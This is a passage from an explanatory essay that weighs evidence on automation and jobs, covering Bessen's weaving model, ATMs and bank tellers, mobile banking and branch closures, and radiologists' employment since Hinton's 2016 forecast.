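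### Whether the model can forecast

Bessen fitted his curve to industries that had already been through both the rise and the fall. Someone using his equations in 1850 would have had data only from the rise and little way of knowing how much cloth people would eventually want. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a simpler version of the model, Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year and got nearly the same predictions for textiles (a correlation of 0.97) and steel (0.99), though not for cars (0.75). He ran this check for a different reason, but it means almost anything that rose steadily over the period would have fitted about as well as productivity did.

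A better test of the theory is whether its predictions hold in data that weren't used to build it. If people's demand for manufactured goods is closer to satisfied than their demand for other things, computers should harm jobs more in manufacturing than elsewhere. From 1984 to 2007, average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3% of jobs a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1% a year elsewhere. When Bessen allowed for fixed differences between individual industries, both associations were negative, though the gap between them remained. The theory therefore predicted the difference correctly, but these data are weak evidence that computers add jobs outside manufacturing.

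He writes that there is "no guarantee" that AI will arrive in markets that resemble cloth, steel or cars, and he limits his approach to the 10 or 20 years after 2018. After that, markets may become saturated, or machines may take over entire occupations. He expected most automation to stay partial until then because the AI of 2018 failed badly at many tasks that people do, but that reason is much weaker now.

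### The hand weavers

Bessen's claim that weaving jobs grew is about factory weavers, and there were hardly any of those before the power loom. Hand weavers fared very differently, above all in Britain, where weaving at home or in small workshops was a skilled and fairly well-paid trade. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that a smaller number of power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand of these weavers within a few decades.

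Hundreds of thousands of hand weavers struggled on in the trade anyway, according to MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), while their real wages dropped to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling. Automation had also caused the good years before that. Machines had made spinning more efficient, and the extra yarn increased demand for weavers, which raised their pay until machines could weave as well.

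The power loom probably doesn't explain the whole collapse in hand weavers' wages. The MIT Stone Center dates the fall to the loom's spread between 1800 and 1820, but power looms wove only about 5% of British cotton cloth around 1815. They wove about 95% by the mid-1840s, so for most of those thirty years hand weavers were competing with a machine that got steadily cheaper to run.

Some weavers could have earned more in a factory but chose not to go, because working conditions there were extremely poor and they would have lost control over their hours. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that the weavers had few other options.

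## Bank tellers and the cash machine, 1970s to 2010

American banks began installing cash machines in 1969, yet in 2010 they employed slightly more tellers than in 1980. Bessen argues that because each branch needed fewer tellers, branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. He explains the growth in weaving jobs in a similar way. His explanation for tellers is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for cotton, partly because the best-known figures for tellers per branch almost certainly count all branch staff.

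### What the machine took over

Before cash machines, a customer had to see a teller to withdraw money, ask for a balance or move money between accounts, as the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology* describes. Cash machines, or ATMs, could do all of this and take deposits. Staff still had to exchange foreign currency, explain charges that customers didn't recognize, and notice when somebody might want a loan, because the machines couldn't.

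The first US cash machine opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, the Conversable Economist. Customers were slow to adopt the machines. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, describes a $50 million push by Citibank in 1977, when most customers at one Queens branch still preferred to wait for a teller. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) credits much of the machines' later growth to Congress's protection of customers whose cards were stolen or misused. Regulators also helped by not treating an ATM as a branch, so a bank could install one where the law barred it from opening an office.

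The United States had about 31 ATMs per million people in 1975 and 1,135 per million in 2000. In *Structural Change in the U.S. Banking Industry*, a Commerce Department study, Cooke (1997) counts 18,500 machines in 1980 and 109,080 in 1994. By 2010 there were about 400,000. Customers made fewer than 10 million ATM transactions in 1975, 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995.

A machine transaction cost the bank much less than one at the counter. Oks puts the costs at 27 cents and $1.07. The trade paper CU Times (2009), looking back at a 1996 article, gives one credit union's figures as 86 cents and $1.97. But banks saved less per customer than per transaction, because people who had queued for a teller tended to do several things at once, and those with a machine nearby might make several separate trips. Cooke reports that operating costs at some banks rose for this reason. On Oks's figures,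 the saving disappears once customers make four machine transactions for each teller transaction they replace. On the credit union's figures, it disappears at a little over two.

### Bessen's two reasons

Bessen's explanation is mainly about branches. He writes that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Banks used the saving to compete for market share by opening more offices, and the number of urban branches rose 43%. In his formula, the branch is the product and tellers per branch are the labor per unit. Because customers don't buy branches, demand for them depends on how many offices banks think will pay for themselves by attracting deposits.

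His second reason is that tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. Small businesses in particular have needs that a machine can't handle, and a teller who knows the owner can sell the firm services that are profitable for the bank. Banks came to see tellers as part of a "relationship banking team", and handling cash mattered less than dealing with people.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, gives the same two reasons and adds that deregulation encouraged banks to open branches. He puts more weight on selling, with tellers introducing customers to credit cards, loans and investment products.

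Relationship banking also makes tellers harder to count. The credit union in the CU Times article had 75 tellers in 1991 and 33 in 1996, but the other 42 had kept their jobs, with expanded duties, as member service representatives. A count of tellers would show 42 lost jobs there, but no change at a bank that gave its tellers the same new duties and kept the old job title.

### What the branch figures count

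Bessen's two numbers are not quite consistent with stable employment. If the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches rose 43%, total teller employment in those branches would have been 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93 of its original level, a fall of about 7%. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers constant.

The figures also appear to come from a study that counted employees rather than tellers. In *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hannan and Hanweck (2008) estimate that employees per commercial bank branch in the average urban market fell from about 20 in 1988 to a little over 13 in 2004. Bessen gives the same numbers for tellers, for the same years and the same kind of market. The paper also reports a 43% rise in urban commercial bank branches, though over a slightly longer period,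 from 1988 to 2006.

Twenty tellers per branch is too many. Cooke counts 65,610 branches in 1994 and 443,000 tellers in 1995, or about seven tellers per branch. Even 13 per branch would have required over 850,000 tellers. *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (Radecki, 1997) puts the typical staff of a conventional branch at the equivalent of 12 full-time employees, including managers and loan officers. So the fall from 20 to 13 is good evidence that branches got smaller, but it doesn't show how many of the seven lost positions were teller jobs.

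The 43% figure is also flawed because it omits savings associations, which took deposits too and were closing branches during these years. Hannan and Hanweck count both kinds of institution and find that urban branches rose by only 13%. Much of the apparent boom was commercial bank branches replacing savings association branches, sometimes through acquisitions. Savings association staff who kept their jobs after a commercial bank took over would count as new jobs in the commercial bank figures.

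Savings association branches employed about 13 people each in 1988 and 12 in 2004. If they made up at most half of urban branches in 1988, the combined figures imply that total urban branch staff fell by roughly 14% to 21%. The estimate is rough because the staffing and branch figures end in different years, but the fall is larger than the 7% implied by Bessen's figures.

### How many tellers there were

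National counts of tellers are more favorable to Bessen, although they differ a good deal. Bessen's own chart combines census records, in which people report their own occupations, with a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers, and switching between them can create an apparent change or hide a real one. Autor's talk *Why are there still so many jobs?* and MIT IDE (2016), a research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, both cite Bessen's book for their numbers. Lewis (2026), a University of Michigan case study titled *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, gives higher totals.

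| Source | Number of tellers | Data series |
|---|---|---|
| Autor's talk | About 250,000 in 1970, about 500,000 some 45 years later | Bessen's book |
| Lewis | Just under 300,000 in 1970, about 600,000 in 2010 | Not named |
| MIT IDE | 500,000 in 1980, about 550,000 in 2010 | Bessen's book |
| Cooke | 484,000 in 1985, 443,000 in 1995 | Not named |
| Bessen's 2015 draft | Up 2.0% a year since 2000, in full-time equivalents | Census and American Community Survey |

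The trend in teller jobs depends heavily on the starting year. Autor says in his talk that the number of tellers roughly doubled in the 45 years after the ATM arrived. But nearly all of that growth came by 1980, when the country had only 18,500 machines, so the ATM can hardly have caused it. From 1985 to 1995, as ATM transactions nearly tripled, Cooke's count of tellers fell by 8%.

The number of tellers grew again after 2000, the period Bessen's argument depends on most. His count of full-time-equivalent tellers rose 2.0% a year, while the whole workforce grew 0.6%. By 2000 there were already about four-fifths as many cash machines as in 2010, so this growth came after most of the rollout. That timing is consistent with banks first cutting staff and then taking years to open branches, but also with the rollout eliminating jobs and something else bringing them back.

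Even in the most favorable reading, tellers fell from about 0.5% of all US workers in 1980 to 0.4% in 2010, because total employment grew by about 40% and the number of tellers by 10%. If tellers had kept their 1980 share, there would have been about 700,000 of them in 2010.

### How much the machine caused

Until the 1980s the government capped the interest banks could pay depositors, so banks competed in other ways, such as free services, extra employees and gifts like toasters (San Francisco Fed, *Productivity in Banking*, 2001). Once the caps went, a bank could attract deposits with a better rate and had less reason to pay for a large staff. Morisi (1996), in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, describes how this competition pushed banks to cut costs and offer new services, including ATMs. Deregulation therefore encouraged banks both to cut staff and to buy machines, so some of the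 staff cuts that look like an effect of ATMs may have happened without them. Deregulation probably matters less after 1988, because the caps had gone by the mid-1980s.

Other laws had limited where banks could open offices. States relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and a later federal law let banks branch across state lines. Stackhouse (2018), in *Why Are Banks Shuttering Branches?*, notes that banks with separate companies in several states could then merge them and turn the spare banks into branches. Some "new" branches were therefore existing banks with a different legal status. Cooke's figures show about 13,900 more branches and 4,000 fewer banks in 1994 than in 1980, so such conversions could account for up to three-tenths of the increase in branches.

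Hannan and Hanweck come closest to separating these causes. They followed over 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004, allowing for fixed differences between markets and for changes that affected every market in the same year. In urban markets, they associate:

- a 10% rise in population with 7% more branches
- a 10% rise in real income per person with 6% more
- permission to branch freely throughout the state with about 10% more.

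Markets with less competition had fewer branches, and cities with worse traffic had more. The Kansas City Fed's *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches?* (2019) also finds that the number of branches in a county closely tracks its population, income and employment.

By these estimates, the ATM can explain little of the growth in branches. The US population grew 21% from 1988 to 2005 and real disposable income grew 66%. By the urban estimates, that growth alone would have produced about 38% more branches, and deregulation would have added a few more. The actual increase, including savings associations, was 13%. Something nationwide must have held branches back, perhaps the failure of savings associations, or ATMs and online banking replacing some branch services. The calculation is crude because it applies differences between local markets to the whole country, but it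 suggests that banks would have opened many branches as their markets grew, even without ATMs.

One of Hannan and Hanweck's results does support Bessen. Staff per branch fell most in the markets where the number of branches grew fastest, as one would expect if smaller, cheaper branches made it worthwhile to open more. But they don't claim that one caused the other. New branches may be smaller than old ones (many were counters in supermarkets, with about half the usual staff), or banks may have spread the same staff over more offices. They think technology is the main reason branches shrank, but they couldn't measure it. A direct test would compare similar markets that got ATMs at different times, but their data don't include the number of machines in each market.

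In the Cleveland Fed article *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, Craig (1997) blamed new technology for the decline in bank employment, which peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6% by 1996. Craig reached this conclusion by eliminating other explanations. Demand was not weak, because bank assets were still growing, and an acquisition reduced jobs by only 1% or 2% after allowing for other differences between banks. The argument covers all bank staff and all their machines, including check scanners and bookkeeping software, not just tellers and cash machines. Cooke, writing in the same year, thought it difficult to separate the effect of technology from that of deregulation.

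Some of the work that branch staff used to do also moved to other people. Radecki describes banks sending customers' calls to large phone centers instead of local branches. KeyCorp's three centers took 39 million calls in 1995 with the equivalent of 609 full-time employees, about the staff of 51 conventional branches. Counts of tellers don't include the people who answered those calls.

The ATM probably made branches smaller and cheaper, and some banks probably opened more of them as a result. But the evidence doesn't show that this effect was large enough to replace the jobs the machines removed. Growth in population and income and looser branching rules all increased the demand for branches, and would have done so without the ATM.

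### Tellers' pay and hours

If the skills that the machine left to tellers became more valuable, their pay should have risen, but the evidence for this is thin. Lewis mentions some signs that banks were hiring more graduates as tellers and paying them more. The Financial Brand, a trade publication, reports that tellers' pay and benefits rose 84.2% over the 20 years to about 2013, based on data from FMSI, a company that tracks branch visits for banks. Consumer prices rose about 60% over the same period, so if the figure doesn't already allow for inflation, the real gain was around 15%, or less than 1% a year. Some of that gain may have been in benefits rather than wages.

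The same company found that tellers handled about 20 transactions an hour in 2003 and barely 15 in 2013. This casts doubt on the idea that automation makes the remaining workers more productive. Tellers may have spent the extra time selling, which the measure does not count. Alternatively, simple transactions may have moved to machines and phones while each branch still needed somebody at the counter. In the second case, the remaining tellers were partly idle, and their jobs were less secure than the national total suggested.

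A bank can keep the same number of tellers but give each of them fewer hours. Bessen accounts for this by counting full-time equivalents, which are total hours divided by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year. These rose after 2000, so the growth wasn't merely a switch to part-time work. Still, Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, while the MIT brief puts the total at about 550,000. If both numbers are right, about four in ten tellers were part-time.

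### One technology, two ways of dividing the work

Automating some tasks doesn't determine how a bank will divide up the rest. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied two departments that processed checks at a large bank they call Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began photographing checks, storing the images on a computer and using software to read the amounts. Managers in one department split the remaining work into narrower jobs, while managers in the other combined it into broader ones.

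The downstairs department handled deposits. Before the bank introduced check-reading software, a proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of checks, turned them all the same way, typed in the amounts and tracked down any error if the total was wrong. By 1999, the software could read the amounts on about 57% of checks. Managers divided the remaining work using a template from the equipment vendor. One group removed staples, another typed the amounts the software couldn't read, and a third, called image balancers, looked for errors on screen.

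According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), an account of the study for general readers, staple removers earned $9.51 an hour, about 5% less than the old operators. Image balancers earned $11, about 10% more, and the fastest typists earned $13.50. The department went from 67 workers per million checks to 53, but nobody was laid off because Cabot kept buying other banks and processing their checks. The added checks came from existing customers changing banks, much as commercial bank branches replaced savings association branches, so they don't show that cheaper processing led people to write more checks.

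Upstairs, clerks dealt with the 3% of checks that had problems, such as overdrafts and stop-payment orders. Each clerk handled one kind of problem, so three people might work on the same customer's check without knowing about each other, and the bank might wrongly charge that customer two fees. The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what was wrong with the old system, gave them 80 hours of training, and then made each clerk responsible for every problem on a set of accounts.

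Before the change, the department needed 650 people to process 65,000 problem checks a day. It needed 530 after managers reorganized the work by combining tasks, but before the images arrived, and 470 a year after they did. Two-thirds of the reduction in staff came from the reorganization, which the bank could have done without the new technology. Managers told the researchers that they had been too busy absorbing other banks to try it. Turnover had been about 30% a year, so the department shrank by not replacing people who left.

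The upstairs clerks also got more responsibility and, in principle, better pay. The bank classed 35% of them as working independently or supervising others, up from 20%. Average pay for lower-level staff rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998, a 27% increase that was smaller than the rise in consumer prices. Most of that decade came before the reorganization, however, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the new jobs paid.

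Both departments eliminated jobs that had mostly gone to high school graduates, but some of the remaining jobs were safer than others. Typists who entered amounts from images no longer had to work where the checks were. SunTrust, another bank, was already sending images from around the country to a fast team of typists outside Atlanta, and the researchers expected some of this work to go abroad. It was harder to replace an upstairs clerk with someone elsewhere when that clerk knew everything that had happened on a customer's account.

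## Bank tellers since 2010: mobile banking and branch closures

The number of teller jobs in the United States fell 39%, from about 560,000 in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025. Oks blames the smartphone, which let people bank without visiting a branch. Research on branch closures mostly supports him, but closures account for only about half of the lost jobs. The pandemic, low interest rates and new job titles probably contributed too.

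### Two counts of tellers

Those totals come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook, which relies mainly on a survey of employers. Oks instead uses the government's household survey and counts only people who work full time for a wage. The yearly figures, published on the St. Louis Fed's FRED website in the series *Employed full time*, show a 45% fall from 2010 to 2025.

| Year | Full-time tellers (household survey) | All teller jobs (employers) |
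|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 342,000 | 608,000 |
| 2010 | 332,000 | 560,000 |
| 2011 | 283,000 | 544,000 |
| 2019 | 241,000 | – |
| 2022 | 164,000 | – |
| 2023 | 163,000 | – |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | – | 294,500 |

Part-time work explains most of the gap between the two counts. In 2010 about 27% of tellers worked part time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so about 409,000 of the 560,000 jobs were full-time. That is still 77,000 more than the household survey found. The household survey counts someone with two jobs only once, under the job with the longer hours. It also relies on people to describe their own work, and a teller who opens accounts may say she is a banker.

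The household figures are noisy. They show a 15% drop in full-time tellers between 2010 and 2011, while the employers' count fell by about 3%. The apparent recovery since 2023 may therefore be mostly noise.

The two counts also disagree about when the decline began. Oks rules out the financial crisis as the cause because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. That is true of full-time tellers in the household survey, but the employers' count fell by 8%, from the 607,960 jobs reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*. Few people used mobile banking in those years, so some tellers probably lost their jobs because of the crisis.

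*The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, Kiernan's analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, finds that job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010. Banks have partly replaced tellers with "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who are expected to sell products and know about lending, so a count of tellers overstates the loss of branch jobs. The new roles resemble the relationship banking that Bessen and Autor described, but their median pay has dropped from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to around $52,000. About 64% of tellers are promoted within three years, but many of these moves are within the occupation, such as from teller to senior teller. Only 4% of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer, and 83% have no bachelor's degree.

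### Why the phone differed from the cash machine

Oks argues that the cash machine took over some of a teller's tasks, but the banking system still depended on branches. Customers kept coming in for everything else, so banks still needed tellers. Phones let customers check a balance, move money or deposit a check from home, so they no longer had a reason to visit. Oks concludes that a technology displaces workers when it replaces the system their tasks belong to, but seldom when it takes over only some of those tasks. Frey and Osborne made much the same point about lamplighters.

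A small extension of Bessen's formula shows the difference. The number of tellers $L$ is the number of branches $B$ times the tellers per branch $t$:

$$L = B \times t, \qquad B = k\,c^{-\epsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of running a branch, $\epsilon$ is the elasticity of banks' demand for branches, and $k$ measures how much customers want a branch nearby. The cash machine reduced $t$, but it also reduced $c$, which gave banks a reason to open more branches. Mobile banking reduces $k$, so banks want fewer branches at any given cost. A high elasticity doesn't protect jobs in this case, because branches haven't become cheaper to run.

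A bank could respond by cutting costs, but that may be no better for tellers than closing branches. Suppose $k$ falls by 40% and the elasticity is 2. To keep all its branches, the bank has to make each one about 23% cheaper to run. If tellers' pay is a third of the cost and the bank saves on nothing else, it has to cut about two-thirds of its tellers. If it cuts no costs, it closes 40% of its branches and loses the same share of its tellers.

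American banks have done some of both. At the 2010 peak the country had more than 90,000 branches, according to Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, and by 2023 it had roughly 20,000 fewer. Dividing the employers' count of tellers by these figures gives about 6.2 tellers per branch in 2010 and 4.8 now. Branches and tellers per branch each fell by about 22%, so closures explain about half of the lost jobs. (The split is approximate. The branch figures leave out credit unions, which also employ tellers, and the latest branch count is two years older than the latest teller count.)

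Oks's essay is mostly about the half of the decline in teller jobs that comes from branch closures. Mobile banking may well explain much of the other half, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. But more capable cash machines and new job titles would also reduce the number of tellers per branch, and we can't separate these causes using national totals.

Customers have left branches much faster than banks have closed them. The share of customers who bank mainly at a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025, according to *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary in Fortune (Schickling 2026). Some banks have closed a larger share of their branches than average. Oks reports that Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. He also cites a fall in its workforce from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but those figures cover all employees, so they are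 weak evidence about tellers.

### Other explanations for the closures

**Online banking.** People could bank from a home computer long before they had smartphones. A reader of Oks's essay pointed to a 2005 Pew poll in which 44% of respondents said they did. But banks kept opening more branches than they closed until 2010, and the number of full-time tellers grew by a quarter from 2000 to 2007. Most customers still had to take paper checks to the bank. Phones have cameras that can photograph checks, and Brookings credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping to make deposits by phone possible.

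Jiang, Yu and Zhang test the effect of phones more directly in *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (2026). Mobile companies extended 3G networks to different places at different times, so the researchers could compare areas with better coverage to areas still waiting for it. Where 3G expanded, tech-savvy households took up mobile banking and banks cut branches. UCLA Anderson Review puts the overall reduction at 1.4%, with twice as many closures in younger counties.

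This is good evidence that phones caused some closures, but 1.4% is a small part of a 22% fall. The method measures only differences between places, so it can't show whether nationwide changes, such as banks redesigning their services around apps, account for the rest.

Mobile banking also led customers to switch banks. In 2010 only the biggest banks had apps, and in 2019 one bank in five still had none. SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* describes research by Charlotte Haendler, who found that when a county's mobile signal improved, depositors moved from small banks without apps to larger banks with them. The small banks closed branches and lent less to small businesses. This complicates Bessen's account, in which relationships with small businesses helped make branch staff more valuable. Banks need deposits to keep up that lending, and customers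 could now move their deposits more easily.

Mergers alone can't explain why the number of branches began to decline in 2010, because the number of banks had been falling for decades while the number of branches grew. But mergers do affect which branches close. In the full study behind their article, *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), Narayanan and colleagues find that banks are much more likely to close a newly acquired branch if they already had one in the same zip code.

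**Lower profits on deposits.** A bank makes money on deposits by paying its customers less than the market rate of interest. Let $\beta$ (beta) be the share of a rise in market rates that the bank passes on to depositors. Narayanan and colleagues assume that customers withdraw their money evenly over ten years and that the long-term interest rate is 2.5%. Ignoring running costs, the value to the bank of each dollar deposited is then

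$$(1-\beta)\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.025^{10}}\right) \approx 0.22\,(1-\beta)$$

A bank that passes on 24% of a rate rise makes about 17 cents on each dollar over those ten years, and one that passes on 34% makes about 14 cents. The average share that large banks passed on ranged from 24% to 34% in the three periods of rising rates since 2004.

The researchers predicted $\beta$ for each branch from the age, income, education and stock ownership of people living nearby. They compared branches of the same bank in the same year, which removes the effect of the quality of the bank's app. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5% of branches a year where customers were most sensitive to interest rates, and less than 2% where customers were least sensitive. Local growth in lending explained very little.

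This explanation only partly conflicts with Oks's. Customers who shop around for better rates also tend to use apps and visit branches less, and an app makes it easier to move money. Narayanan and colleagues attribute both habits to technology. Their method explains which branches closed, but not why the national total began to fall in 2010. Banks also opened more branches in the same rate-sensitive areas, because customers who shop around are easier to win from a competitor.

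Low interest rates are an alternative explanation that fits the timing better. After the 2008 crisis market rates were close to zero, so banks couldn't pay depositors much less than the market rate, which made branches that collected deposits worth less to them. If low rates were the main cause, the sharp rise in rates from 2022 should have stopped the decline in branches. Closures still outnumbered openings in 2023, although that is a short test.

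The pandemic sped up a decline that was already well under way. The household survey shows a loss of 91,000 full-time tellers from 2010 to 2019 and another 78,000 by 2023. Large banks closed nearly 8% of their branches in the year from June 2020, about double their average rate. Using cell phone location data, Narayanan and colleagues found that branch visits fell 31% at large banks and 15% at small banks between 2019 and 2021. They describe the pandemic as a "teachable moment" in which customers learned that they could manage without a branch. Without apps, most of those customers would presumably have had to come back.

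Banks in some other countries have closed a far larger share of their branches than American banks. Branch numbers have fallen by 85% in the Netherlands and by as much as 90% in parts of Scandinavia. Phone payments spread faster in many places outside the United States, which fits Oks's explanation, though these countries also differ in other ways.

Mobile banking is the most convincing single explanation for the closures, because branches kept closing when interest rates rose and after lockdowns ended. How many of the lost teller jobs it explains is much less certain.

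### A bank that launched an app and kept its staff

If an app takes over routine work, branch staff could in principle move to more valuable work, as Bessen and Autor suggest tellers did after the cash machine. Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues studied whether this happened at a large Latin American bank with over 10,000 employees (*Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, 2026). In June 2018 the bank launched an app that let customers open accounts, take out small loans and get cards. It promised not to lay anybody off, and it rewarded branch staff for sales made through the app. The study concentrates on account managers, who open accounts and sell loans, so it provides little evidence about tellers.

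Output per worker rose by roughly 20% in the study's headline figure and by about 11% in its estimate for individual workers. Account managers did more of the simple work, such as opening accounts, much of it for new customers. They didn't sell more mortgages or investment products or make more loans to small businesses. Hiring and departures stayed about the same.

In January 2021 the bank began to change how it judged account managers, giving most weight to small-business loans but leaving their financial incentives unchanged. Small-business lending then rose sharply, while sales of mortgages and investments, which the new targets didn't favor, stayed flat. Long-serving staff adapted more slowly, and staff with better managers adapted faster.

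Until 2021 only specialists could complete a small-business loan, and the reform that changed the targets also removed that restriction. Account managers may have ignored these loans after the app arrived simply because they were the specialists' job. The researchers also date the reform at each branch from the first small-business loan that an account manager completed there, which builds some of the initial increase into the comparison, but not the later growth. Mortgages and investments are better evidence because selling them was already part of an account manager's job. The app freed up time for it, yet sales didn't rise.

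The January 2026 draft is preliminary. Sadun, one of its four authors, submitted an abstract for a conference in July 2026 that gives the same main results and still describes the paper as unpublished.

The bank's staff kept their jobs partly because of its promise, but also because the app brought in many new customers, particularly in areas where the bank had previously had few, and this created more work. American banks had fewer people left to sign up, and phones mostly changed how their existing customers banked. The study also covers the app's effects only to the end of 2019, about 18 months after the launch, which is too short to show whether customers who had learned to use the app would eventually stop visiting branches.

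### How people use the teller story

Public figures have used tellers to argue both that technology destroys jobs and that it doesn't. In June 2011 President Obama said that businesses had learned to operate with far fewer workers, and gave the ATM as an example. The blog post *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), from the Conversable Economist, disputes his example with Bessen's evidence that teller jobs had grown. But by May 2011 employers' count of tellers was 10% below its 2007 level, so Obama was right that teller jobs were falling, though ATMs were probably not the reason.

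After Bessen's book came out in 2015, the teller story became a popular reassurance about automation. Oks notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited it in 2017 to explain why he was a "denier" about technological job loss. There were 37% fewer full-time tellers in 2017 than in 2010.

Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that there are more bank tellers now than when the ATM was created, and that they have "pretty good wages". Oks says there are far fewer. Whether Vance is right depends on the starting date. The University of Michigan case study gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, shortly after the first American cash machine, so by that count the 339,200 jobs of 2025 are slightly more and Vance is literally correct. But total employment has about doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of workers. The number of tellers has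 also fallen by a third since 1980, when cash machines were still rare and there were about 500,000 tellers. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics projection is right, the number will be below its 1970 level by 2035.

Vance's point about wages is also partly right. Tellers' median pay was $43,030 in 2025, 16% below the median for all workers, compared with 29% below in 2010. After inflation, their pay rose by about a fifth over those fifteen years. The rise may mean banks kept the tellers with the most useful skills, but pay also rose quickly in many low-wage jobs after the pandemic.

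In August 2026, Schickling, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, wrote that AI is closer to its "ATM phase" than to its mobile banking phase, meaning that it automates some tasks and helps with many more, while most jobs keep the same basic form. He expects serious disruption only if companies redesign their work around AI, and he thinks fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown. Oks agrees that fitting AI into existing jobs will displace relatively few people, but he is less reassured by the history because he expects AI eventually to lead to firms that may not need people at all.

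Schickling's main evidence is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with employment elsewhere. This can't show how long AI will automate tasks without reducing employment, as ATMs once did with tellers. Teller employment also looked healthy in 2006, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 608,000 jobs and projected 13% growth by 2016. Its forecast for 2010 to 2020, made when banking apps already existed, was still for 1% growth. The Bureau warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it expected the number of branches to keep growing, though more slowly.

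## Radiologists: why some tasks are hard to separate from the job

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would read medical scans better than they could. Ten years later the United States has more radiologists than in 2016, and hospitals struggle to hire enough of them. The usual explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job and is hard to separate from the rest. But a Chinese company that runs health checks has separated much of the scan reading from the other work, and now employs 60% fewer radiologists for the same number of images.

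### The record since 2016

The number of American radiologists has grown 17% since 2016, according to The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, while the US population has grown about 6%. The article says their average pay rose from about $350,000 to $570,000. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36% over that decade, so the real gain was around 9% on Works in Progress' figures and closer to a fifth on The Atlantic's.

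Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who was in the room when Hinton spoke, cites two more signs of a shortage. American training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has approved more than 1,000 AI tools for radiology. Approvals don't show how much radiologists use the tools, though. Imas reports in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that 66% of doctors use at least one AI tool, but that figure covers all specialties, and doctors mainly use AI to dictate notes and support diagnoses. Most of the radiology tools available in 2025 looked for one condition in one type of image. A radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover even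 a modest part of a day's work.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said that his timeline was off by about a factor of three, which would extend it from five years to about fifteen, or 2031. Gans separates Hinton's forecast about reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which also depended on what else they do and how hospitals would respond.

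### What radiologists do besides reading scans

Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also:

- oversee scans while they are in progress
- explain results to the doctors treating the patient, and sometimes to the patient
- check whether a doctor has ordered the right scan, and change the scanner's settings
- teach trainees and the technologists who run the machines.

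This limits how much work AI can take over by reading scans, but it doesn't guarantee that jobs will survive. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital with 30 radiologists would have work for 20.

One reason that hasn't happened may be that AI isn't good enough yet. Works in Progress says that models beat people on standardized tests but do worse in hospitals, and that most can only find abnormalities that were common in their training data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees. In a remark that Willison posted on his blog in 2025, Narayanan said he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the workforce was growing. He suggested that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks might therefore be incomplete. He also suspects that people find it plausible mostly for other people's jobs, because few would describe their own work as a list of tasks that a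 machine could do one by one.

Economists have responded by changing their models. Older models treat the tasks in a job as separate, so automating one has no effect on the others. Three papers from 2026 drop that assumption in different ways.

### When one task multiplies another

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) assumes that the quality of a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole output. For example, a perfect reading of a scan is useless if the radiologist then tells the surgeon about the wrong kidney. The idea comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, and the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

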